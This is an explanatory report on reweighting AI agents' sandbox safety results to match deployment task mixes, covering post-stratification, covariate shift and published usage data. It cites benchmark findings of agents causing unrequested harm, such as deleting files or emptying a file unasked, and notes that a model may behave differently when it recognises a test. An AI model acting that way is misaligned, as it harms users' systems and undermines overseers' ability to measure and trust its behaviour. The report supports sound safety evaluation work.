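# Reweighting sandbox safety results to match how AI agents are used in deployment

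## Why a sandbox rate is not a deployment rate

Reweighting is a statistical correction for tests whose mix of cases differs from the mix in real use. In safety testing of AI agents, it gives some kinds of test run more weight and others less, to estimate how often an agent would act unsafely if its tasks came in the same proportions as those from real users. The arithmetic is simple, and actuaries applied it to death rates in the 1840s. The accuracy of the estimate depends on two assumptions that cannot be verified from the calculation.

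### Agents, sandboxes and unsafe actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. A coding agent, for example, may read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply. A session is the whole exchange and may contain one tool call or several hundred.

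An agent with this much access can do damage while trying to help. It may fix a permission error by opening the files to every account on the machine, or reset a whole database when a small change would do. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers such choices in part of its test set, where the request is reasonable and nobody has planted a trap, but some of the available ways to do the job are risky. Evaluators call the harmful choices unsafe actions. Each test has its own list of what counts as unsafe, so two published rates of unsafe actions may measure different things.

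Developers can observe such actions safely by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where its actions cannot affect real systems. Hu and colleagues create a new sandbox for every task and fill it with source code, configuration files and a version history. After the agent finishes, they inspect the commands it ran and the changes it left.

The usual summary is an unsafe-action rate, the share of sessions, turns or tool calls that contain at least one unsafe action. The choice of unit matters a good deal. If an agent makes 20 tool calls in each of ten sessions and only one of the 200 calls is unsafe, the rate is 10% of sessions but 0.5% of tool calls.

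### Tests built to provoke failures

If developers drew sandbox tasks at random from ordinary use, the agent would behave well on most of them. Test builders therefore choose tasks on which they expect trouble. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they occur in deployment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives figures of both kinds. On a set of prompts built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, 17.8% of responses broke the company's harassment rules. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would do so in conversations broadly representative of recent traffic. The first figure is roughly 300 times the second, though the denominators are not quite the same and both figures are for chat, not agents. OpenAI cautions in this card and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error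 rates on such sets do not represent average traffic. The Astra card's tests of agents' actions also use challenging examples.

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 150 shell-scripting tasks, takes selection further. Chen and colleagues started from 200 harmless tasks. For each one, a language model proposed a small wording change that left something unspecified or gave the agent more discretion, and wrote a hidden test for one harm. An agent then attempted the altered task. If it finished the task and also caused the harm, the task became a candidate. If not, the first model analyzed the attempt and tried again, up to five times in all. Of the 1,046 candidates, Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that two judge models rated most valid. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them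 twice. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user hadn't asked it to change.

Four newer agents that were not used to build the set then attempted each task once. On average, they completed the task in 95.1% of runs, but they did so without causing the harm in only 37.0% of runs and caused the harm while completing the task in 58.2%. Including runs in which the agent failed its task, the harm occurred in 60.7% of runs, which is the set's unsafe-action rate per run.

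These numbers are good evidence that a finished task may hide damage, and that requests that lead weaker agents to cause harm also do so with stronger ones. They do not mean that six in ten coding sessions end in harm, because a task entered the set only if it had already gone wrong at least once. The rate was much lower before this filtering. In the search records, the first rewording produced a completed task with harm in 16.1% of attempts with one proposing model and 21.1% with the other, and those rewordings were already meant to cause trouble. The 60.7% figure can also undercount harm, because each hidden test looks for a single harm in the final state of the sandbox and misses any other harm, as well as any that the agent undid before it stopped.

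The way test builders report results makes the problem easy to overlook. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. Such a proportion looks like a probability that would hold in deployment, but it describes only the results on the test set.

### Two parts of the gap

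An agent's overall failure rate depends on the mix of tasks because it fails at different rates on different kinds of task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agent smolagents, with GPT-5 as its language model, on several kinds of task. The agent deleted files without being asked in none of the code-generation tasks and 24% of the file-management tasks. A test set with equal numbers of the two would give a rate of 12%. With nine code-generation tasks to every file-management task, the same agent would have a rate of 2.4%.

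To write this in general, divide the runs into cells. A cell is one combination of recorded features, such as "coding task, long session, write access". For cell k, let pₖ be its share of the sandbox runs and aₖ the unsafe-action rate within it there. Let qₖ be its share of real use and bₖ the rate within it in real use. The shares qₖ together make up the deployment mix. Then

sandbox rate = Σ pₖ aₖ

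deployment rate = Σ qₖ bₖ

where Σ means adding up over all cells. Yu and colleagues in effect compute single terms of such a sum when they propose multiplying a test's failure rate by how common the situation is among real queries. For an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, they combine a 2.2% failure rate on self-harm requests with a prevalence of 0.05%, which comes to about 1 query in 100,000. For hateful content, 4.9% times 0.14% gives about 7 in 100,000. The failure rates differ by a factor of two and the products by a factor of six.

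Subtracting the first sum from the second, and adding and removing Σ qₖ aₖ on the way, splits the gap in two:

deployment rate − sandbox rate = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) aₖ + Σ qₖ (bₖ − aₖ)

The first sum comes from differences in shares, and the second from differences in rates within cells. The sandbox rates in the table below are from Do and colleagues; the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Cell | Share of sandbox tasks | Share of deployment tasks | Rate in sandbox | Rate in deployment |
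|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 50% | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| File management | 50% | 10% | 24% | 30% |

Here the sandbox rate is 12% of tasks and the deployment rate is 3.9%, a gap of −8.1 percentage points. Differences in the shares account for −9.6 points, and differences in the within-cell rates account for +1.5. Reweighting replaces the sandbox shares pₖ with the deployment shares qₖ but keeps the sandbox rates aₖ, which gives 2.4%. The remaining 1.5-point gap comes from the within-cell rates, and no other weights consistent with the deployment mix would reduce it.

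Because the two parts can have opposite signs, correcting only one may make the estimate worse. Suppose the deployment rates were 8% and 40%, which would make the true overall rate 11.2%. The raw estimate of 12% would be nearly right by accident, while the reweighted estimate of 2.4% would be far too low.

Demographers use a slightly different split, which Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) explains that she weighted the difference in rates by the average of the two populations' shares, and the difference in shares by the average of their rates. With the numbers in the table, this gives −10.6 and +2.5 points. Neither split is more correct, but the uneven one suits this report because its first part is exactly the change that reweighting makes.

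In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. They separated the error due to a changed mix of conversations from the error due to a test environment that did not match the real one. The environment mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. For the worst-predicted behaviour, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2. With a perfectly faithful environment, their largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. These results are a reason not to expect too much of reweighting, but they don't settle how much it can help. The study began with real traffic, so its mix of conversations was already close to right,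 whereas a hand-picked sandbox starts with a mix much further from that of deployment.

Selection can also distort the second part, the rate inside each cell, as it does in VeriHarm-Bench. Even if we put all its tasks in a cell called "shell scripting, short session" and give that cell its proper share of deployment, the rate inside the cell still comes from tasks kept after a search for harm, which ordinary shell-scripting requests did not go through. Recording how vague each request is, and using that as a further feature, would move some of the distortion into the shares, where reweighting can correct it. It would probably not move all of it, because Chen and colleagues selected on the harm itself and not only on the wording.

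### The two assumptions

The reweighted rate equals the deployment rate only if Σ qₖ aₖ = Σ qₖ bₖ. Unless the differences between aₖ and bₖ happen to cancel across cells, two conditions must hold.

One is covariate shift. Statisticians call the recorded features covariates, and the term describes the case in which the mix of features differs between test and deployment while behaviour given those features stays the same. In symbols, bₖ = aₖ for every cell that occurs in deployment. Written for a single situation with features x, the condition is

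P(unsafe | x, deployment) = P(unsafe | x, sandbox)

where the bar reads "given". The name can mislead, since what the method needs is the half of the definition that does not shift. The condition also concerns averages. An agent may behave differently from one session to the next within a cell, as long as the cell's average is the same in both places. It fails when something outside the recorded features changes behaviour, for instance when a model recognises that it is in a test.

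The other condition is overlap, which means that every situation found in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the sandbox (if qₖ > 0, then pₖ > 0). Survey statisticians impose the same rule on their samples; *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) states it as a nonzero probability of selection for every unit in the target population. Without overlap, some aₖ in the sum does not exist, and reweighting cannot supply it because the sandbox has no runs of that situation to weight. The sandbox may also contain situations that never occur in deployment, and these receive a weight of zero.

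The second part of the gap is harder to measure because it needs cases from both sides. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) study a model that predicts whether people have jobs. They trained it on data from West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, compared with 61% in Maryland. To find out why, they compare the model's error for similar people in the two states, using only the kinds of people found in reasonable numbers in both. They account separately for the drop in accuracy that comes from people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia.

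The two conditions are in tension. Narrower cells make covariate shift more plausible, because the runs in each cell resemble the real sessions more closely, but they also leave more cells with no runs.

### Where the method comes from

The calculation goes back to an argument about public health. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that it compare the health of districts by their average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison replied the next month that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, so a district with many children would look unhealthy for that reason alone. He kept each district's death rates at each age and calculated what its average age at death would have been if it had London's age distribution. Statisticians now call this direct standardisation. It is the sum Σ qₖ aₖ with age groups as the cells, and from 1883 the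 Registrar-General used it routinely in reports for England and Wales.

The choice of cells can reverse a conclusion, as it did in an early study of death rates. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared 341 deaths among Danish doctors with the number expected from the general population's death rates, an approach called the sister method. Using rates by age for the whole country, he expected 301 deaths, so doctoring looked unhealthy. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, he expected 392, so doctoring looked rather safe. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the answer. That is still reasonable advice for agent tests when there are enough runs to follow it.

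Survey statisticians face the same problem with their samples. One standard solution, which *Worth Weighting?* (2017) traces to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, weights each respondent by the inverse of the probability of selection, so a person with a 1-in-100 chance of entering the sample stands for 100 people. Another solution, post-stratification, sorts respondents into cells after the survey and weights each cell by its known share of the population. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) writes the population mean as a sum over such cells. Post-stratification is the natural choice for sandbox results because a survey designer usually knows the selection probabilities, while a developer who picked tasks by judgement has no such probabilities and must get the cell shares from data on use.

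Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied the idea to fitting predictive models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), and explicitly linked it to sample surveys. His weight is the density of the covariates in the population divided by their density in the observed data. For cells, this is the importance weight qₖ / pₖ, which is 1.8 for the code-generation tasks in the table and 0.2 for the file-management tasks. Shimodaira showed that with large samples this weight is best when the fitted model has the wrong form, and that equal weights are best when the form is correct.

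A developer who reweights sandbox results before release needs more from the method than Neison did, because the developer has no deployment counts and treats the result as a forecast. Neison had death counts for every district, and his standardised figure was a hypothetical one for comparing places on equal terms. His comparison of ages was still fair even if people in a district would have died at different rates under London's conditions. But if an agent behaves differently outside the sandbox, the developer's forecast is wrong by the whole second sum.

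## What is known about how agents are used

Reweighting sandbox results requires the deployment shares qₖ, which have to come from records of real use. A company that runs its own agent has the best records, because it can sort every session into its sandbox's cells. Outsiders mostly rely on the percentages these companies publish, in categories chosen for other purposes. Anyone can also download some collections of sessions, which come from programmers who donated them or from agents working on public projects. Researchers can sort these sessions as they like, but the sessions come from a narrow group of users.

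### Figures from the providers

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the widest view of individual agent actions. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models, and had Claude label each one. Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and this share fell as tasks became more complex.

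Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it measured duration in Claude Code, its own coding agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Half-hour sandbox runs would therefore resemble very few real turns, although those few account for a disproportionately large share of the agent's work.

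A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), classifies whole sessions by purpose, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Fixing code accounted for 26% of them, writing new code for 25%, operating software (such as deploying or configuring it) for 17%, planning or exploring for 14%, data analysis or prose for 13%, and testing code or directing other agents for 5%. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. In about 2% of sessions, the average was above 100 actions per prompt.

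*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff use OpenAI's agent Codex. Software work leads in all three groups, but OpenAI's staff do more research and business tasks. The paper calculates task shares for each user and then averages over users, so someone who made one request counts as much as someone who made a thousand. An average over users can differ greatly from a share of total use. For engineers at client organisations, Codex produced 26.8% of the average person's AI output but 88.3% of the group's total, with ChatGPT producing the rest. A developer who wants a rate per session or per turn therefore needs shares of sessions or turns rather than averages over users.

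An agent may take no action in a turn. Johnston and colleagues report that 60.3% of Codex turns in the week before June 11, 2026 used at least one external tool. If a sandbox contains only tasks that require tools, the rate it measures applies at most to those turns, and the developer must account for the other roughly 40% separately.

The largest published sample, from Microsoft, appears in *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). It uses GitHub Copilot records from June 2026 and covers 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million language model calls, or about 59 per session. The paper studies the load on computing systems and gives totals without the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot sort the sessions into new cells.

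### Looking across providers

Each of these companies sees only its own customers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers agents from many companies by studying 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. It uses downloads to estimate how much people use the tools. Software development accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of downloads. However, a download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool.

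*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and found a quite different mix of fields from Anthropic's. Of 86 deployed systems, 48% were used in technology, 44% in finance and banking and 42% in corporate services, with respondents free to name several fields. The two sets of figures can both be right, because the survey counts each system once however many people use it, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The survey still suggests that a mix taken from API traffic can give little weight to fields where many organisations already rely on agents.

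### Sessions that anyone can read

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from programmers who installed a logging tool and let it publish their records. The sessions contain more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), followed by routine version-control work (12.6%) and writing new code (12.1%). A sandbox that only has tasks to write or repair code leaves out much of what these programmers asked for.

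*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 agent runs, including failed ones, from 40,565 public projects on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their projects. Anyone can view the logs of GitHub's cloud agents when a project is public, so the runs could be downloaded without asking users to donate them. File operations made up 39.9% of the tool calls, and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) made up 37.4%.

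Anyone combining datasets on agent use has to check the units first. Richards and colleagues use "session" for a single execution of the agent, which is closer to a turn in other datasets, and "task" for the whole exchange, of which they count 363,624. Treating their sessions as whole exchanges would make the exchanges look much shorter than they are.

### Measuring how far apart two mixes are

Before reweighting, it helps to know how much the sandbox mix differs from the deployment mix. Total variation adds up the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs, and halves the result:

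TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

In the earlier example, code generation and file management each made up 50% of sandbox tasks, while in deployment they made up 90% and 10%. The total variation is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40 of every 100 sandbox tasks would have to change category to match deployment. The measure runs from 0, for identical mixes, to 1.

Reweighting also cannot change the result by more than the total variation multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest unsafe-action rates among the cells. In the example, the rates are 24% and 0%, so the limit is 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 percentage points. The actual change, from 12% to 2.4%, equals the limit, as it always does with two cells. With more cells, the change is often smaller because some of the differences cancel.

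Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each mix with the average of the two. With mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) / 2,

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ)

where an empty cell adds nothing to its sum. In the example the average mix is 70% and 30%. The first sum comes to 0.126 and the second to 0.168, so the divergence is about 0.147 bits. It also runs from 0 to 1, but a given difference in shares counts for more in a rare cell than in a common one. An increase from 0% to 4% adds more than an increase from 50% to 54%.

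Merging two cells can lower either distance but never raise it, so a sandbox may look close to deployment only because the categories are broad.

### A test set built from real sessions

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from real use, recorded in the internal logs of one organisation whose employees work with OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The test measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether they act safely, but anyone building a safety test this way would face the same difficulties.

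The logs held 450,766 calls to language models, which formed 110,170 sessions. The agent had at least one tool available in 76,155 of these sessions, which serve as the reference for real use. Removing scheduled jobs, instructions to helper agents and other automatic messages left 40,713. Of these, 6,995 had a clear request, contained no secrets and did not repeat another session. A program could check the outcome of 5,260 of those. The researchers rebuilt 414 as test tasks, with a cleaned copy of the files the agent had worked on, and kept 281 after manual review.

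They then sorted several test sets into the same categories as the real sessions. WildClawBench and Claw-Eval were made for OpenClaw. SWE-bench consists of reported bugs in software projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of hard command-line tasks. WebArena and WorkArena test agents on websites, and OSWorld tests them on a desktop computer. The 11,638 later sessions in the table come from a period that supplied none of the 281 tasks.

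| Test set | TV, original sessions | JSD, original sessions | TV, later sessions | JSD, later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.263 | 0.120 |
| WildClawBench | 0.370 | 0.283 | 0.427 | 0.336 |
| Claw-Eval | 0.538 | 0.335 | 0.621 | 0.402 |
| WorkArena | 0.798 | 0.607 | 0.871 | 0.710 |
| SWE-bench | 0.804 | 0.615 | 0.823 | 0.640 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.971 | 0.905 | 0.978 | 0.922 |
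| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A distance of 1.000 means that a test set and the real sessions have no category in common. The distances are measured from one organisation's use of one program, and the order could be reversed for a company whose staff used agents mainly to operate websites. Even RealClawBench has a total variation distance of 0.271 from its own source. Part of this difference is deliberate, because rare categories were given a minimum number of tasks to make the results informative about them.

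Lv and colleagues also report a much smaller divergence, 0.0294 bits, between the 281 tasks and the source when they use five broad task types. The broader categories probably explain most of the difference. The divergence is below 0.05 bits for each of three other measures: the number of user turns, tools available and tool calls.

They define a distribution-weighted score for results that should reflect actual demand. It is the sum Σ qₖ aₖ with pass rates in place of unsafe-action rates. But they report no values for it, and the leaderboard uses the plain average over the 281 tasks.

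Over the five task types, a divergence of 0.0294 bits allows a total variation of at most about 0.20, which limits how much weighting by type could change an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest plain average, 65.8%, and passes between 58.7% and 70.1% of tasks depending on the type, so weighting could move its score by at most about 2.3 points. Gemma 4 31B ranges from 25.1% to 56.1%, so its score could move by up to about 6 points. Weighting matters more when an agent's results vary more across task types, and unsafe-action rates may well vary more than pass rates.

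### Labelling both sides the same way

A usage share can be meaningfully multiplied by a sandbox rate only if both describe the same cell. The classifier in the Codex study sorts tasks by the outcome the user requested, regardless of which tools the agent used. A sandbox builder might instead put every task in which the agent moves or deletes files under "file management". Suppose 30% of real tasks fit the builder's definition, but users ask for file management as such in only 10%. With a sandbox rate of 24% for file management and 0% elsewhere, the classifier's 10% share gives a deployment rate of 2.4%, while the builder's 30% share gives 7.2%.

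The remedy is to run one classifier, with one set of written definitions, over both the sandbox runs and the deployment sessions, and to give it the same kind of evidence for each. Lv and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Given only the task, the marking criteria and the final answer, it agreed with human judges in 31.7% of cases. A judge model given records of what the agent had done agreed in 81.5%. A classifier given full sandbox transcripts but only the first prompt of each real session could make quite different mistakes on the two datasets.

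A shared classifier removes the mismatch in definitions, but its mistakes still distort the result. Return to the equal sandbox and the 90/10 deployment mix, and let the classifier put 10% of each kind of task in the wrong group. In deployment it now labels 18% of tasks as file management, of which half are really code generation. In the sandbox, the groups keep their equal sizes but each contains some tasks of the other kind, so their unsafe-action rates become 21.6% and 2.4% instead of 24% and 0%. Reweighting gives

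0.18 × 21.6% + 0.82 × 2.4% ≈ 5.9%

although the correct answer is 2.4%. If the labels were pure noise, reweighting would do nothing at all and leave the raw rate of 12%.

A developer can correct the shares by checking a sample of labels by hand. Let s be the fraction of real members of a cell that the classifier finds, and f the fraction of non-members that it wrongly includes. Then

true share = (labelled share − f) / (s − f)

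Here this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%, the correct value. The sandbox is usually small enough for people to check all its labels, and doing so also restores the rates.

Classifier errors distort the estimates for rare cells most, and in safety work these are often the cells that matter. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If its classifier caught 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, the true share would be about 0.34%, less than half the published figure. These error rates are hypothetical, but they would look excellent in most validation reports.

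The checks that providers publish are helpful but fairly coarse. In more than 90% of the sessions that Anthropic's June study labelled as creating or changing code, separate automatic records showed that code had changed. This supports the study's separation of coding from other work, but not its separation of fixing code from writing it. Labelling errors can also be skewed in one direction. In the February study, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is an upper bound.

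People also disagree about how to label agent systems. Three annotators sorted the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey by field, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.636, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Who is missing from the logs

Usage data omits some people who opted out of sharing it or never opted in. The Codex study's figures on task difficulty come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. That part of the study excludes organisations, where 17.3% of active users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. The GitHub logs similarly leave out private projects and anything that runs on a programmer's own machine.

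Another gap in the data is unattended agent runs. The June study of Claude Code excludes sessions started from a script or another program, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. RealClawBench removed scheduled jobs. Nobody is present during these runs to stop a bad action, so their unsafe-action rate could easily differ from the rate in the sessions that remain.

The data also omit some of the work agents do. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops groups of similar actions that come from too few customers, so unusual uses do not appear. RealClawBench tended to lose or simplify tasks that depended on private services, credentials or unstable outside systems, where a mistake could do real damage. Donated sessions may leave out failures, because programmers who give up may never save a record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success score of 73.2 out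 of 100 would fall to 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero.

The logs can also include tests. Anthropic cannot separate these from real work in its API traffic, and several of the riskiest groups of actions in that traffic look like security evaluations. A developer who weighted sandbox runs by the uncorrected shares would be matching them partly to other people's tests.

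Gaps in the logs could considerably change the estimated rate of unsafe actions. Suppose the logs cover 70% of use and reweighting gives a rate of 2.4% for that part. If the missing 30% had no unsafe actions, the overall rate would be about 1.7%. If it had the same rate as file management in the sandbox, 24%, the overall rate would be about 8.9%. Collecting more of the same logs would not narrow this range. Narrowing it requires some information about the missing users, even if only from a small sample in a few organisations.

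### How fast the mix moves

Anthropic found that sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code use between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. These changes alone imply a total variation distance of at least 0.17 between the two months' usage distributions. If an agent acted unsafely in 6% of sessions operating software, 2% of sessions writing or analysing data, and 1% of all other sessions, its overall rate of unsafe sessions would have been 1.80% in October and 2.25% in April, a 25% increase with no change in the agent.

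Tasks have become harder as well. Johnston and colleagues estimate that in December 2025, 2.1% of sampled Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more without AI. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The users are changing too. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users and were growing in number more than three times as fast as developers. Across providers, Stein found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

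The mix of tasks may change more slowly inside a single organisation. Task types in RealClawBench's cleaned sessions diverged by only 0.0135 bits between its two periods. A company with its own logs can check this, and may find that it needs to update its task shares less often than it would expect from the public figures.

Some apparent changes in how agents are used come from how runs are recorded. In the GitHub data, 35,080 of the 54,299 runs from November 24 to December 8, 2025 were requests for code review, a type that is rare at other times. Richards and colleagues think that GitHub briefly logged these requests as agent runs. A developer who estimated the deployment mix from those two weeks would have given code review most of the weight.

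Published figures also lag behind actual use. The data in the June study of Claude Code ends in April, and in mid-November 2026 Anthropic's public dashboard of Claude use was still dated June 26. More recent numbers often cover only one group. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported that data analysis made up 48.1% of Claude Code sessions used for research. In the broader June study, data analysis and prose together made up 13%.

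When the shares change, a developer that has kept the sandbox rate for each cell can update the estimate by redoing one sum. It needs new test runs only for kinds of work that the sandbox did not cover well.

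## Post-stratification: weighting groups of test runs

To post-stratify, the developer groups sandbox runs into cells, calculates the unsafe-action rate in each, multiplies each rate by the cell's share of deployment, and adds the products to get Σ qₖ aₖ. The standard error estimates how much this result could vary by chance. The arithmetic takes minutes, but it is harder to choose the cells and handle those with few runs or no failures.

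### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs an agent in 250 sandbox sessions for each of four task types, with these invented results:

| Task type | Unsafe sessions | Rate in sandbox | Share of deployment | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 5 of 250 | 2% | 60% | 1.20 |
| Data analysis | 10 of 250 | 4% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Configuring software | 30 of 250 | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
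| Managing files | 55 of 250 | 22% | 3% | 0.66 |
| Total | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 4.30 |

The raw rate is 10% of sessions and the post-stratified rate is 4.3%. The last column also shows where a fix would help most. Halving the rate for configuring software would prevent about twice as many unsafe sessions as halving the rate for managing files, although managing files looks much worse in the sandbox.

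If a cell has nₖ runs, the variance of its observed rate is about aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ. Multiplying the rate by qₖ multiplies the variance by qₖ², so

standard error = √( Σ qₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ )

The standard error here is 0.67 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.0% to 5.6%. Writing code accounts for 63% of the variance because it makes up such a large share of use. Another 250 coding runs would cut the standard error to 0.55 points, while another 250 file-management runs would barely change it. A developer looking for faults would probably add the file-management runs instead.

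The formula assumes that runs are independent, but they aren't if the developer repeats tasks. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test for agents, has 328 cases from only 76 source tasks, so it computes its intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. Suppose the 250 runs in each cell of the example were 25 tasks repeated ten times. If all ten repeats of a task always ended the same way, the standard error would be √10 times larger, or 2.1 points. Real results can come close to this. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent each prompt to chat models three times and found that a small subset of prompts caused most of the failures. Several prompts failed all three times, and most never failed. However, the test turned off the models' randomness, which makes repeats more alike.

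The formula also treats the deployment shares as exact. If the developer had estimated them from a random sample of real sessions, the standard error would be 0.70 points with 500 sessions and 0.80 with 100. Studies often combine exact and estimated shares. For example, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses post-stratification to estimate how many web pages AI wrote, with exact page counts for the better-connected parts of the web and estimated counts for the rest.

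### Choosing the cells

A feature is worth using if it predicts unsafe actions and also predicts which situations ended up in the sandbox. To see why it needs both, suppose that the agent had write access to a database in 50 of the 250 coding runs. Four of those 50 were unsafe (8%), compared with one of the other 200 (0.5%). So 20% of the sandbox's coding runs had this access, but suppose only 5% of real coding sessions do. Splitting the cell lowers the coding rate from 2% to

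0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 0.9%

and the overall estimate from 4.3% to 3.6%. The size of the correction is the product of coding's share of use (0.60), the difference in how common the access is (0.15) and the difference between the two rates (7.5 points). If either difference were zero, the split would correct nothing.

Splitting a group can make the estimate less precise if the unsafe rate is the same across the split. Suppose only 25 of the 250 coding runs were in Python, while Python accounts for 60% of real coding, and the agent is unsafe in 2% of sessions in any language. Splitting by language does not change the expected estimate, but it raises the standard error from 0.67 to about 1.1 percentage points because those 25 runs now represent 36% of all use.

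*On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2020) recommends choosing features mainly for how well they predict the outcome, and secondarily for how well they predict inclusion in the sample. Grouping members with similar outcomes into cells reduces both bias and noise, while grouping them by their chance of inclusion reduces bias but may not reduce noise. For agents, good candidates are probably the type of task, what the agent can change or delete, whether a person approves its actions, and how vague the request is.

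Developers could group tasks by how often agents fail them, but they would have to predict the difficulty of real requests from their text, because nobody has scores from several agents for each real session. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses a similar grouping for ordinary test questions. It rewrites them in different styles, and the rewriting fails more often for hard questions, which leaves too many easy ones. To restore the balance, the paper groups questions by their average score across all the models tested. It can do this because its target is the original question set, where every question already has a score.

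Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. In Si's example, a survey that adjusts for sex, race, education, age and US state has 8,000 cells. Ten task types, four session lengths, three levels of access and the presence or absence of human approval would make 240 cells, or an average of about four per cell for 1,000 sandbox runs. Post-stratification would also require usage data on the share of deployment in every cell, while raking needs only separate totals for each feature. The usual remedy for small cells is to merge them, which reduces noise but brings back some of the bias that the split removed.

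### Cells with no unsafe runs

Suppose none of the 250 coding runs had been unsafe. The estimate falls to 3.1%, and the standard error falls to 0.40 points because aₖ(1 − aₖ) is zero for coding. This amounts to assuming that the unsafe rate for coding, which makes up 60% of all use, is known to be exactly zero.

But an agent that is unsafe in 1.2% of coding sessions would still have no failures in 250 sessions about 5% of the time, since 0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper limit for the cell is therefore about 1.2%. (For n runs with no failures, the limit is about 3/n.) Since coding has a 60% share, the estimate could be leaving out up to 0.72 percentage points of unsafe sessions, nearly a quarter of the 3.1%.

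The same figure applies if all 1,000 runs in the four cells were safe. Treating the runs as a single group would give an upper limit of 0.3%. After weighting, the limit is 0.72%, because in the worst case all the undetected risk is in coding, the most common kind of work. Adding up separate limits for the four cells would give 1.2%, which is too pessimistic because 1,000 safe runs in a row would be almost impossible if all four rates were at their limits.

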